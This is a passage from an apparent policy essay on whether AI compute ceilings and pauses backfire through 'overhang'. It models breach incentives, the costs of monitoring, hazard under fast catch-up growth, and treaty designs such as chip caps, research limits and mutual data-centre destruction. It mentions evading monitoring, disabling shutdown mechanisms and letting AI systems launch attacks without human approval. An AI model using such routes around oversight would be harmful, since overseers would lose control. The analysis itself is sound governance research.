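Under the two-year ceiling, with chips and algorithms on trend, a company might want to train a model one order of magnitude above the ceiling. On the first day, the chips that trained a ceiling-level model in three months would need 30 months to train it. Two years later, with more chips and better methods, the company could train it in about 12 days, leaving other companies and regulators far less time to notice. The reward for breaking the limit would also be larger, because a full three-month run would then produce a model nearly two orders of magnitude above the legal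 ceiling.

As a given capability gets cheaper, more companies can also reach the ceiling, which puts more of them in a position to break the rule. If each company at the ceiling had an independent 5 percent chance of breaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year would be 14 percent with three companies and 40 percent with ten.

However, the company's rivals have an overhang too. If they notice the breach early, they can start equally large runs, leaving the company that broke the rule with only its head start. The size of that head start depends heavily on how quickly the breach is detected. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says that under an agreement with near-real-time checks, a country that defected first might have only hours to do something decisive.

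### A pause between two countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the time to respond shrinks as a pause goes on. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop capability research for 36 months. Safety research continues, and each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months. The pause acts like a ceiling at each country's current level, except that it also stops the research that would produce better methods.

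A follower that secretly breaks the pause progresses through its own research, which speeds up with compute, and through diffusion, which is the know-how it picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month and provides 81 percent of the follower's progress at first. It fades as the gap closes, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own slow research. That is why a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

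The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are based on judgments by Lifland and colleagues. They put the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

After two years of compliance, the follower has 16 times as much compute. Since research speed again rises with the square root of compute, the follower's own research would be four times as fast, but diffusion would be no faster. This cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 5.74 months. The gap in capability hasn't changed, but the leader has less than half as long to discover a breach and respond.

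### Paying for enough monitoring

Better monitoring can make up for a shorter response time, but it costs money. Gan calculates when the cost becomes too high.

1. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances and the other never responds, 1.0 in an open race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If a country discovers a breach in time, it restarts its own research and both end up with the race payoff of 1.0.
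2. A country that breaks the pause and is caught with probability *p* can expect 3.2 − 2.2*p*. This is no better than the 2.5 from complying if *p* is at least 32 percent.
3. If monitoring would reveal a breach at an average rate of *m* findings a month, the chance of discovery within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For this to reach 32 percent, *m* × *w* must be at least 0.383.
4. Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay more than 1.5, and *m* can be at most 0.0556.
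5. The response time *w* must therefore be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months. This is the critical window.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

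The catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9. Until then cooperation is supportable, meaning both countries would accept the agreement and keep to it as long as each expected the other to. After that, enough monitoring could still deter a breach, but both countries would rather race than monitor that much. The agreement can fail even before month 18.9. If each country expects the other to cheat, both will. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret advance also still has a 68 percent chance of going undiscovered until it is too late.

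Gan considers two ways to make the agreement last longer. In the first, both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it, which cuts the assumed risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent. This makes cooperation worth more, so the critical window shrinks to 5.44 months and the agreement is supportable until month 25.5. In the second, monitoring costs half as much, so the critical window falls to 3.45 months and the agreement is supportable until month 31.8. The pause then has only 4.2 months left, so it would end on schedule before a secret program could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never sign.

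### How much depends on the inputs

These dates are not forecasts, because they depend on illustrative values from Gan's earlier model for compute growth, its effect on research speed and the 18-month takeoff period. The payoffs are also assumed. In the example, survival is worth 1 and strategic control 4, and the two countries would share control equally after a race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Gan writes that the values for survival and control are not based on evidence.

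Small changes in the assumptions can move the end date a lot. Cooperation is supportable only until month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart after discovering a breach, or if compute doubles every three months. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for worldwide chip sales, the same equations give an end date of roughly month 27.

Two other assumptions matter more. One is that a follower gains something decisive by passing the frozen frontier, even briefly. But in Gan's calibration, a follower that broke the pause on the first day would still reach the end of the takeoff period after the leader, even if the leader waited out all 36 months. The leader would restart with far more research capacity and finish in month 39.6. The follower therefore has little reason to cheat if finishing first is what counts.

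The other is that the injured country would really restart. Lifland and colleagues call computing power held back by an agreement "dry tinder", because it could fuel a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. A larger overhang could therefore make a race more dangerous. Up to a point, this helps the agreement, because both countries have more to lose. Under Gan's formulas, if the chance of catastrophe in a race were 50 percent instead of 40, cooperation could be sustained until about month 28. Above 53 percent, however, the injured country would do better to keep waiting than to join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible and no amount of monitoring would deter a breach.

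In the takeoff scenario behind the model, a race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, which is well past that point. When Gan uses the scenario's risks instead of the milder ones in the main example, cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the countries haven't done enough safety research to make the threat of a race believable.

The problem is worse between near equals. At the start of the pause, a follower that is six months behind, has as much compute as the leader and relies entirely on its own research would need 4.4 months to catch up. At the baseline cost of monitoring, that agreement could never begin. The leading American AI companies are also close together, so a voluntary agreement among them on common limits may resemble this case more than the main example. But companies have an advantage over countries, because a government can turn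 their agreement into law and punish a breach.

### Would a rate limit slow the clock?

Gan does not answer this question. The agreement in the paper is always a full mutual pause. The paper considers slower progress only when the leader slows down alone while the follower races.

The equations still allow a rough extension. Suppose both countries raise capability each month by 0.5 percent of the takeoff scale, about 40 percent of the leader's full speed at the start, and stay the same distance apart. A follower that breaks the limit now has to catch a leader that is still advancing, which takes longer, but it also has better AI to speed up its research.

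At first the moving target slows the follower more than the better AI helps it. After 24 months the catch-up time is about seven months, compared with 5.74 under a pause. If nothing else changed, cooperation would be supportable until about month 24 instead of month 18.9. By about month 32 the two effects cancel out, and from then on the follower catches up sooner than it would have under a pause.

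The cost of monitoring could remove a rate limit's advantage earlier. During a full pause, any capability research is a violation, whereas under a rate limit inspectors have to tell permitted research from research that goes too fast. If this made monitoring about 40 percent more expensive, cooperation would end around month 19 again. A rate limit therefore probably doesn't prevent cooperation from ending, and whether it delays the end depends on how much more the monitoring costs, which nobody has measured.

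The clock also accounts only for compute. Under a ceiling that allows research, a follower would have its own unused methods as well as more chips, so the response window would probably shrink faster than in the table.

### Leaks and theft

Unused methods can also leak while every licensed frontier developer is obeying the limit. The longer the limit lasts, the more secret methods there are to leak. If companies find methods at a steady rate, and each method has the same small chance of leaking every year, there would be about four times as many leaks over a four-year ceiling as over a two-year one.

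Companies commonly learn from one another through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that American security agencies accuse Chinese companies of doing this to American frontier models. Distillation can bring a follower close to the permitted frontier, but it can't reveal a method that no available model uses.

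Lifland and colleagues expect limits on American companies to slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The point about algorithms holds only if the limit slows research. Under a ceiling that doesn't slow research, the models available to distil stop improving, but the algorithms that could be stolen keep getting better.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences are not strong enough to rule out theft. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that assessments place both companies at or below the third of RAND's five security levels. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, considers this well below what is needed against a state like China.

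RAND's levels are about protecting model weights, and training methods may be harder to protect. Weights are very large files, while an engineer can remember the main idea of a method and take it to a new job. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies increasingly sue competitors and former employees over trade secrets, partly because AI technology has little other legal protection. But a lawsuit cannot remove knowledge a rival has already gained. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff. The company expects more people to apply for jobs under false identities.

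Not every stolen method would be useful. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that some innovations depend on a company's private data or on its particular combination of models, hardware and supporting software. A thief would also need enough chips to use the rest. Even so, leaks could do more damage than Gan's model allows for, because in that model a follower can learn from the leader only until it catches up, whereas methods the leader has not yet used could help the follower overtake it.

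Better security would delay catch-up. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time at the start of a pause from 12 months to 14.9. Mehta notes that stricter security could slow AI development, which is a serious drawback in a race but a much smaller one under a ceiling. Lifland and colleagues think slowing capability progress while quickly improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead.

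### Why a limit may get stronger with age

In Gan's example, cooperation eventually stops being supportable partly because monitoring costs stay fixed. In practice, inspectors gain experience and their tools improve. Small improvements would be enough at first. If monitoring became 17 percent cheaper over the first two years, cooperation would still be supportable at month 24, and a 39 percent fall would keep it supportable until about month 32. Over a much longer pause, however, diffusion would hardly matter and the catch-up time would halve every year, so monitoring costs would also have to halve every year.

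Lifland and colleagues favour trying moderate limits early because this sets a precedent and teaches institutions how to run stricter ones. A limit that lasts may also gain supporters, such as the inspectors who enforce it, companies that have built their business on permitted models, and members of the public used to slower change. These groups could make it politically harder to repeal the limit or breach it openly, though they would do less to prevent a secret breach by another country.

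Gan treats each review of the agreement as a separate game but acknowledges that repeated renewal could make cooperation easier, because a country that cheats now loses the benefit of later agreements. False alarms could make cooperation harder. Investment could make it easier or harder, since the model assumes that countries keep buying chips at the same rate throughout the pause. If a pause discouraged investors, the overhang would grow more slowly.

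The naval treaty of 1922 gives some support to both views. Its members chose to extend the ban on new battleships after eight years under it, but Japan was dissatisfied and left a few years later despite its familiarity with the ban.

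## Is a delayed but faster rise more dangerous than steady progress?

The third premise of the overhang argument is that a given gain in capability is more dangerous when it happens quickly. A limit that ends in catch-up growth will also have delayed powerful AI, so whether it does net harm depends on how much more dangerous the faster gain is.

### The case for steady progress

Safety research depends on feedback. Researchers find out how a model misbehaves, change its training and check whether the change worked. Critics of the pause proposed in 2023 argued that it would damage this process. During the pause, researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, whose problems they already understood fairly well. Afterwards, capability would rise too quickly for them to notice and fix a failure before the next model arrived. Small steps also let developers use a well-tested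 model to check its successor, but after a large leap the old model may be too weak to help.

The critics cited the years before 2020 as evidence. Safety researchers had no general-purpose language models worth studying then, and much of their theory had little bearing on the systems developers later built. But the comparison with a ceiling imposed today is loose, because researchers would still have very capable models to study.

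Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that time is more useful for safety work once the dangerous system exists. The paper divides the wait into the time until developers can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, and any deliberate pause between building it and releasing it. Researchers can study only precursors until AGI exists, but afterwards they can probe the real system under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom therefore assumes very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. Under a wide range of assumptions, the best pause comes after AGI is built and lasts months or a few years. In many scenarios, it is also better to reach AGI sooner.

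A ceiling today would put the delay in the less productive period. But the phases are Bostrom's assumptions, and the paper considers only the interests of people now alive. It assumes that success would raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, so launching at once would lengthen the average life even if the chance of killing everyone were as high as 97 percent. That makes long delays look harmful, but Bostrom acknowledges that very long ones can be worthwhile if future generations count too.

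These calculations do not include the overhang. Bostrom mentions it only in a list of ways a pause could backfire, where he warns of "explosive advances" in a world that has had no practice with intermediate systems.

### Harmful, or just less helpful?

Defenders of a pause reply that the overhang argument conflates two claims: that the overhang cancels part of the time a pause gains, and that it leaves the world worse off than no pause would. If developers make up nine months of a 12-month delay, the pause still gains three months, which is disappointing but may be worth having. Larsen and colleagues likewise weigh the harm from faster progress later against the value of the time gained.

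Defenders of a pause also question how much time with strong models it would take away. Many critics think the most valuable safety work will happen in a short window just before superintelligence. If that window would last only a year or two without a pause, a pause could shorten it much only if developers used up the overhang within months.

Gan's takeoff scenario, in which growing compute lets a company catch up partly after a 12-month pause, shows the size of the trade.

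| Months spent in | No pause | Pause at the start | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half of the capability scale | 15.1 | 21.1 | +6.0 |
| Upper half of the capability scale | 2.9 | 2.1 | −0.8 |

The company gives up 0.8 months with the strongest models in exchange for six more months with weaker ones. Assuming all months within each half of the scale are equally useful, the pause is a net loss only if a month in the upper half is worth more than about 7.5 months in the lower half. The real threshold is lower, because the extra time comes at the very bottom of the scale and the company also moves faster through the levels just above it. Someone who accepts Bostrom's phases could reasonably consider this a bad trade, while someone who thinks researchers can already learn most of what they need from today's models would gladly accept it.

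### Adding up the danger

More time with models is not always good, because people can learn from them but are also exposed to their dangers. Gan follows Bostrom's earlier work in separating two kinds of danger. State hazard is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability. Step hazard is the danger per unit of capability gained in building a stronger one. During a pause, step hazard stops but state hazard continues. Slower progress adds months of state hazard without changing the total step hazard of reaching a given capability.

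Gan adds up state hazard and step hazard over the takeoff period. A cumulative hazard of *H* gives a probability of 1 − e^(−*H*) of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. In the AI Futures Project's example, that probability is 75 percent without any limit, so *H* is 1.386. Gan attributes half of this hazard to each type and places three quarters of the total in the upper half of the capability scale.

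If safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause is a pure waste when compute stays constant. Gan gets a different result when compute grows.

1. The company waits with its weakest model, whose state hazard is only 0.00235 a month. Twelve months add 0.028.
2. After the pause, more compute carries the company through every level faster than before. The state hazard of the climb falls from 0.693 to 0.492, a saving of 0.201.
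3. The climb covers the same distance, so its step hazard stays at 0.693.
4. The new total is 1.386 + 0.028 − 0.201 = 1.213, which gives a probability of about 70 percent. The pause has lowered the risk by 4.7 percentage points.

The company waits at capability levels where waiting is nearly safe, then moves quickly through the levels where waiting is riskier, and all of the benefit comes from the overhang.

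A pause lowers the risk only if it starts before month 12.8, and a later one raises it. At month 12.8, the company's model is dangerous enough that another year with it adds about 0.27, which cancels the saving. By the same equations, a pause starting in month 15 would add 0.62 and save only 0.25, raising the probability of catastrophe to about 83 percent.

Under these assumptions, including that safety research is useless, steady slowing is more dangerous than an early pause followed by a faster rise. Gan finds that cutting a company's capability research to 7.7 percent of its compute raises the risk by 5.4 points, because the company spends longer at every level, including the dangerous ones. Making the company do its research with models from 21 months earlier raises the risk by 16.8 points, because this rule slows progress most near the highest levels.

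The size of these effects depends on the 75 percent starting point, which many people would consider far too high. If the risk without any limit were 10 percent, the early pause would lower it by only about 1.2 points.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give a general version of the reasoning about state hazard. Let *A* be the level of technology and δ(*A*) the danger per unit of time at that level. Then

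cumulative risk = ∫ δ(*A*) ÷ (d*A*/d*t*) d*A*

Each level adds risk equal to its danger divided by the speed at which society passes through it. If danger depends only on the level, moving faster can never raise the total risk. Stopping forever at a level with any danger makes catastrophe eventually certain. This last result applies only to a permanent stop, although 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, uses it to argue against technological pauses in general. A two-year ceiling adds two years of exposure, which can be a small amount, as step 1 above shows.

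### If danger rises faster than speed

Gan's surprising result depends on assuming that step hazard is proportional to speed. If a company goes twice as fast, each month is twice as dangerous, but the climb takes half as many months, so the total risk stays the same. Taken literally, this means that even an instant jump adds no risk by being sudden, so accepting the assumption means rejecting the third premise. Suppose capability research continues behind a 12-month ceiling and the company then jumps straight to 0.21 on the capability scale, the feasible frontier at that point. If safety research is useless, the equations give a risk of about 73 percent, which is still lower than with no ceiling.

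Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula for risk allows other possibilities by making danger per unit of time proportional to (d*A*/d*t*)^ζ, where the exponent ζ (zeta) sets how strongly danger responds to speed. If ζ is zero, danger depends only on the level of *A*. If it is 1, each advance carries the same danger however quickly it follows the last one, as in Gan's model. Above 1, advances are more dangerous when they come close together.

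There are good reasons to expect the exponent ζ to be above 1 for AI. A safety team can study only so many new models at once, and when models arrive quickly, a flaw the team would have caught at a slower pace may pass unnoticed into the next model. But nobody has measured ζ, and it could also be below 1, for instance if one careful review can cover several advances.

The newer *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) considers a hazard that rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, the counterpart of Gan's step hazard. In that case, as 2PM quotes the paper, "faster growth increases transition risk". The safest growth rate may then be finite, but it is still above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that it "may easily be high". They are writing about technology as a whole, so their conclusion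 does not establish how fast AI in particular should advance.

Gan mentions that the exponent could be higher but does not calculate the effect. The table shows that effect for the same 12-month pause, again assuming that safety research is useless. The hazard on the path without a pause is unchanged, so all the differences come from the faster climb.

| ζ | Change in step hazard | Change in cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
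|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.17 | 70% |
| 1.5 | +0.13 | −0.04 | 74% |
| 2 | +0.29 | +0.11 | 78% |
| 3 | +0.70 | +0.53 | 85% |

The pause becomes harmful when ζ reaches about 1.6, where doubling the speed makes each month about three times as dangerous. If state hazard were a quarter of the total risk instead of half, the threshold would be about 1.2. A modest departure from Gan's assumption can therefore reverse the result.

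The exponent ζ matters more when the release is sharper. Without a ceiling, the company would take ten months to reach 0.21. If it covered that distance in one month after the ceiling, a ζ of 2 would make the step hazard about 0.50 instead of 0.05. The chance of catastrophe from those steps alone would rise from 5 percent to about 40 percent.

### If safety research works

The calculations so far leave out anything researchers learn during the delay. In Gan's main scenario, a company spends 5 percent of its compute on safety, and each month of that research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. This rate is an assumption, chosen to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict outside assessment would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats such a regime as a 12-month pause during which compute stays constant.

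The next table compares four uses of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. After the pause, safety research returns to its usual share of compute. In the first column of results, the company resumes its old pace, so the overhang has no effect, while in the others it can catch up. The 40 percent figure is Gan's input, and the other figures follow from the scenario's equations, extended to a ζ of 2 in the last column.

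| Safety research during the pause | Old pace afterwards | Catch-up, ζ = 1 | Catch-up, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless, then and later | 76% | 70% | 78% |
| Half speed, because all compute serves customers | 57% | 70% | 78% |
| Usual speed | 40% | 52% | 59% |
| 2.2 times the usual speed, because capability research's compute moves to safety | 15% | 20% | 24% |

Once safety research works, catching up raises the risk even when ζ is 1. The company still spends less time with each dangerous model, but its researchers also have less time to learn before the next one. In the third row, the pause removes 35 points of risk without the overhang and 23 with it. The overhang takes away about a third of the benefit, but the pause still helps a great deal. The exponent would have to exceed about 3.7 before this pause did harm, at which point doubling the speed would make each month 13 times as dangerous.

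The second row, with a ζ of 2, is much worse, and the pause does harm. Safety learning continues at half speed during the pause because some of it needs no dedicated compute, so 12 months yield six months' worth of knowledge. But the company reaches the top of the scale only 5.2 months late, so its strongest model has slightly less safety research behind it than it would have had without the pause.

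Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the same conflict between technology that people can speed up and safety that improves on a fixed schedule. Suppose the danger at time *t* is *A* × *x*, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is a safety factor that falls as (1 + *t*)^(−2). If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, cumulative risk over all time is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and survival is impossible. Speeding up technology and safety together is harmless in their simplest model, but speeding up technology alone can be fatal. Catch-up growth after a limit is dangerous for this reason, unless the new chips and methods speed up safety research just as much.

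### Is a later month worth more?

Gan also tests Bostrom's idea that stronger models make safety research more productive. In these tests, capability research pauses for 12 months while its compute goes to safety research. Capability progress then resumes at its old pace, so there is no catch-up growth.

Even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff period, pausing at the start is still best, because early knowledge protects against every later hazard and this outweighs the greater productivity of later work. If half of what researchers learn becomes obsolete over the takeoff period, the best time to begin the pause moves only to month 2.1. If both are true, it moves to month 9.2, and pausing then lowers the risk by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for pausing at the start.

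So Bostrom's preference for a later pause is justified only if late research is productive and early work loses much of its value as models change. Even then, the early pause achieves most of the benefit in Gan's scenario. Obsolete knowledge reduces that benefit more than bad timing does, since the early pause would have lowered the risk by 60 points if all of its lessons had lasted.

Waiting too long is dangerous in either case. With constant productivity and full transfer of knowledge, an extra month spent this way stops being worthwhile at month 16.7. If the company instead sends all its compute to customers, waiting stops being worthwhile at month 14.8. By then the current model is very dangerous, and little of the rise remains for new knowledge to make safer.

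### When each side is right

The case against pauses is strongest when a limit delays AI without producing much safety knowledge. This could happen if companies use the freed compute to serve customers, if researchers can learn useful things only from much stronger models, or if what they learn soon becomes obsolete. A limit is also likely to do harm if it begins late in the takeoff period or ends in a rush with ζ well above 1.

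This objection applies more strongly to a ceiling that lets capability research continue than to a pause that stops it. If safety research continues at its usual speed during a 12-month ceiling, and the company then crosses the stored gap to 0.21 in one month, the takeoff period ends only 1.9 months late. The risk is about 65 percent if ζ is 1, but 75 percent if ζ is 2, in which case the ceiling achieves nothing. A 12-month pause on capability research would leave the risk at 52 or 59 percent, respectively. The risk is lower mainly because the pause gives safety researchers more time before the most dangerous models arrive.

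The defenders are right that an early limit leaves the world much better off, even if a steep climb follows, provided the limit redirects effort to safety and the lessons carry over to stronger models. Steady slowing can work equally well under these conditions. Gan tests ten sets of assumptions under which safety research works, varying factors such as how fast knowledge becomes obsolete. Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, which slow capability throughout the takeoff period, lower the risk by 15 to 71 points. An early pause that moves compute to safety lowers it by 21 to 68 points.

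Whether a longer pause lowers the risk also depends on how productive safety research is. If ζ is 2 and safety research is useless, extending the pause from 12 to 24 months raises the risk from 78 to 85 percent. With research at its usual speed and productivity, the same extension lowers the risk from 59 to 45 percent.

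## Can a limit be designed so that less overhang builds up?

Catch-up growth needs a stock of unused chips and methods, so keeping that stock small can make a limit safer. Governments could slow chip production or research into better methods. They could also make chips unusable if the limit collapses, or control how fast companies draw on the stock after the limit ends.

### Limiting the supply of chips

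The most detailed rules for chips come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until it can be built safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades. They would have preferred to limit capability itself, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They therefore chose a compute cap, with these main terms:

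- Countries ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. For models that already exist, the ban covers further training above 10²³.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
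- Chip factories may make AI chips only if inspectors can track them. The treaty's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, "may impose limits on total annual production".

Only the production limit acts directly on the compute overhang, and it is optional. The draft says any limit should let countries replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but it gives no figure and doesn't cap the total stock.

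Under a strict version, factories would only replace old chips with equally powerful ones, and the overhang in the two-year example with inputs on trend would fall from 1.9 orders of magnitude to about 0.5. The 0.8 that chips contributed would disappear. Algorithms would improve 3.5-fold over the two years instead of 12-fold, because research in the model of Whitfill and colleagues depends on computing power for experiments.

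A fixed stock of chips would mainly hurt customers, because companies could expand their services only by using those chips more efficiently.

A production limit also leaves existing chips in place. By the draft's arithmetic, 16 H100s would need two years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, so 100,000 of them would need less than three hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could leave other countries little time to react to a breach. Dismantling the chips and their factories might give other countries a decade or more, but the world would lose the services those chips provide. The draft instead requires a country that wants to leave to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. A country that broke the treaty would not do this, so other countries would have to rely on sanctions, sabotage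 or, as a last resort, military strikes.

### Limiting research

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training methods that could evade monitoring, better ways to make AI chips, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. A technical body would decide which projects to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it didn't advance general capability.

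They call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but consider them necessary here because better algorithms would undermine the chip rules. They assume that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After one year, about five H100s could do what 16 can do now, and after three years a single H100 would be more than enough. Inspectors might eventually have to monitor home computers.

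That may be too pessimistic if the chip limits work. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, they would be about 59,000 times as efficient after ten years. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the gain would be only about 12-fold if algorithms started improving at the same pace but computing power for experiments was frozen. But sudden advances can be lost in averages. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

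Enforcement would require monitoring researchers as well as computers. Scher and colleagues counted the contributors listed in technical reports and estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier models. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The list of approved methods would also help, because an unfamiliar method in a monitored training run would be evidence of illegal research. However, the draft leaves runs below 10²² operations unmonitored, so researchers could still test some ideas in secret.

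Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project suggest a narrower approach, adding a limit on pretraining research to Pachocki's proposed limit on perplexity to keep unused methods from piling up. A perplexity limit already needs auditors to read training code and data, because companies could cheat. For example, a very capable model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinitely bad perplexity on ordinary text. The same auditors might be able to do some of the checking for forbidden pretraining research.

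This narrower rule would not restrict post-training. Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone may already be enough to turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build still smarter systems despite the cap. If they are right, limiting pretraining research would reduce the overhang without stopping capability from rising.

Limits on research may also work poorly without limits on chips. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that many past improvements in pretraining helped more at larger scales. A company with ten times the chips may therefore get more out of a method it already knows, even without new research. Forethought treats this as moderate evidence that restricting algorithms alone would be ineffective.

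### Publishing research

Governments could instead let companies do research but make them publish it. This is central to Plan A, the policy that AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends and presents as a scenario. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) explains that, to a first approximation, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Countries could then discuss methods that worried them and perhaps agree to ban them.

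Requiring companies to publish their methods weakens their incentive to look for better ones. If a company finds a way to halve its costs and keeps it secret, it can undercut its rivals or keep the savings as profit. If it has to publish the method, its rivals can halve their costs too, and competition passes most of the savings to customers. Lifland and colleagues use this argument for a smaller American proposal, under which companies would spend perhaps 25 percent of their compute on published safety research. A company that used this compute to improve capability would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

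Some of the incentive would remain. If a method works better at larger scales, the company with the most chips may still gain the most from it, even after publishing it.

However, publication also spreads the advances that companies still make. In Plan A, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. If each company again has a 5 percent chance of a breach per year, the chance of at least one breach in a given year is 71 percent with 24 companies, compared with 14 percent with three. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that a company or country could gain a large advantage almost instantly by using all the methods that the agreement had banned.

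On the other hand, publication would leave no secret methods to leak or to give one company a private lead, and governments could estimate the algorithmic overhang from the published work. Publication therefore makes most sense when governments control chips tightly, because a public method is much less dangerous if nobody can run it on a large scale without inspectors noticing.

Openness could also make safety research worse. Lifland and colleagues expect companies to keep their best code out of any experiment they have to publish, so researchers might study systems unlike the ones in use. They suggest starting with about 5 percent of compute and letting auditors approve some redactions.

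### Destroying chips if the agreement fails

Plan A does little to prevent a compute overhang. As Forethought describes it, the deal pauses progress in software from about 2030 while countries keep building chips, partly because more compute could help make AI safer. Total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes a takeoff driven by AI research about five times as fast. At that rate, if the deal collapsed in 2033, a takeoff that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks. In 2040 it would take less than a day. If research speed instead rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the same takeoff would take five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040.

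Plan A's safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat to destroy the data centres of any country that breaks the deal. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and put them all in data centres that both countries can audit. In Forethought's account, almost all American data centres would then be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones would be in Canada, within America's reach. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If either country detected a breach, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres. Chip factories and robots would have to be within reach too, or the country that broke the deal could quickly rebuild.

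The idea resembles an earlier proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Under that proposal, countries would deter any rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its projects. Plan A makes such an attack easier by deliberately putting each country's chips within the other's reach, and it makes a breach of the agreement the trigger.

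The threat works only if countries can detect a breach and respond before the takeoff is over. A delay of several days could be too long, because the country that broke the deal might already have copied its model weights and methods to a safe place, disabled the shutdown mechanism or sent troops to defend its data centres. A third AI power would make this more complicated. If some European data centres were within China's reach, for example, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

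Forethought worries most that the country that kept the deal would not carry out the threat. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or keep its own and race. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from attacking first in nuclear deterrence would here discourage China from punishing the breach.

China's threat to destroy the data centres would be harder to believe than the American one. In Plan A's figures for 2040, the United States has a little under twice China's compute, but its advantage is ten to one in the chips that each country stores out of the other's reach. Destroying the data centres would therefore leave China much further behind.

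Either threat would be most credible in the early years, when carrying it out would destroy mostly data centres. By the late 2030s, it could destroy most of the physical economy, just when the overhang is largest. Governments would also have to stay convinced for a decade that a fast takeoff was worse than that loss. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems launch the attack without human approval. This would prevent governments from hesitating, but a false alarm could destroy both countries' data centres before anyone could intervene.

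It may also be unclear what counts as a breach. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes the standoff over compute in detail but lacks decision procedures. Countries that cannot agree on which methods to ban may not agree on whether someone has used a banned one. Even if the threat were carried out perfectly, it would destroy only the chips, and whoever rebuilt first could still use the published methods.

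### Releasing the stock slowly

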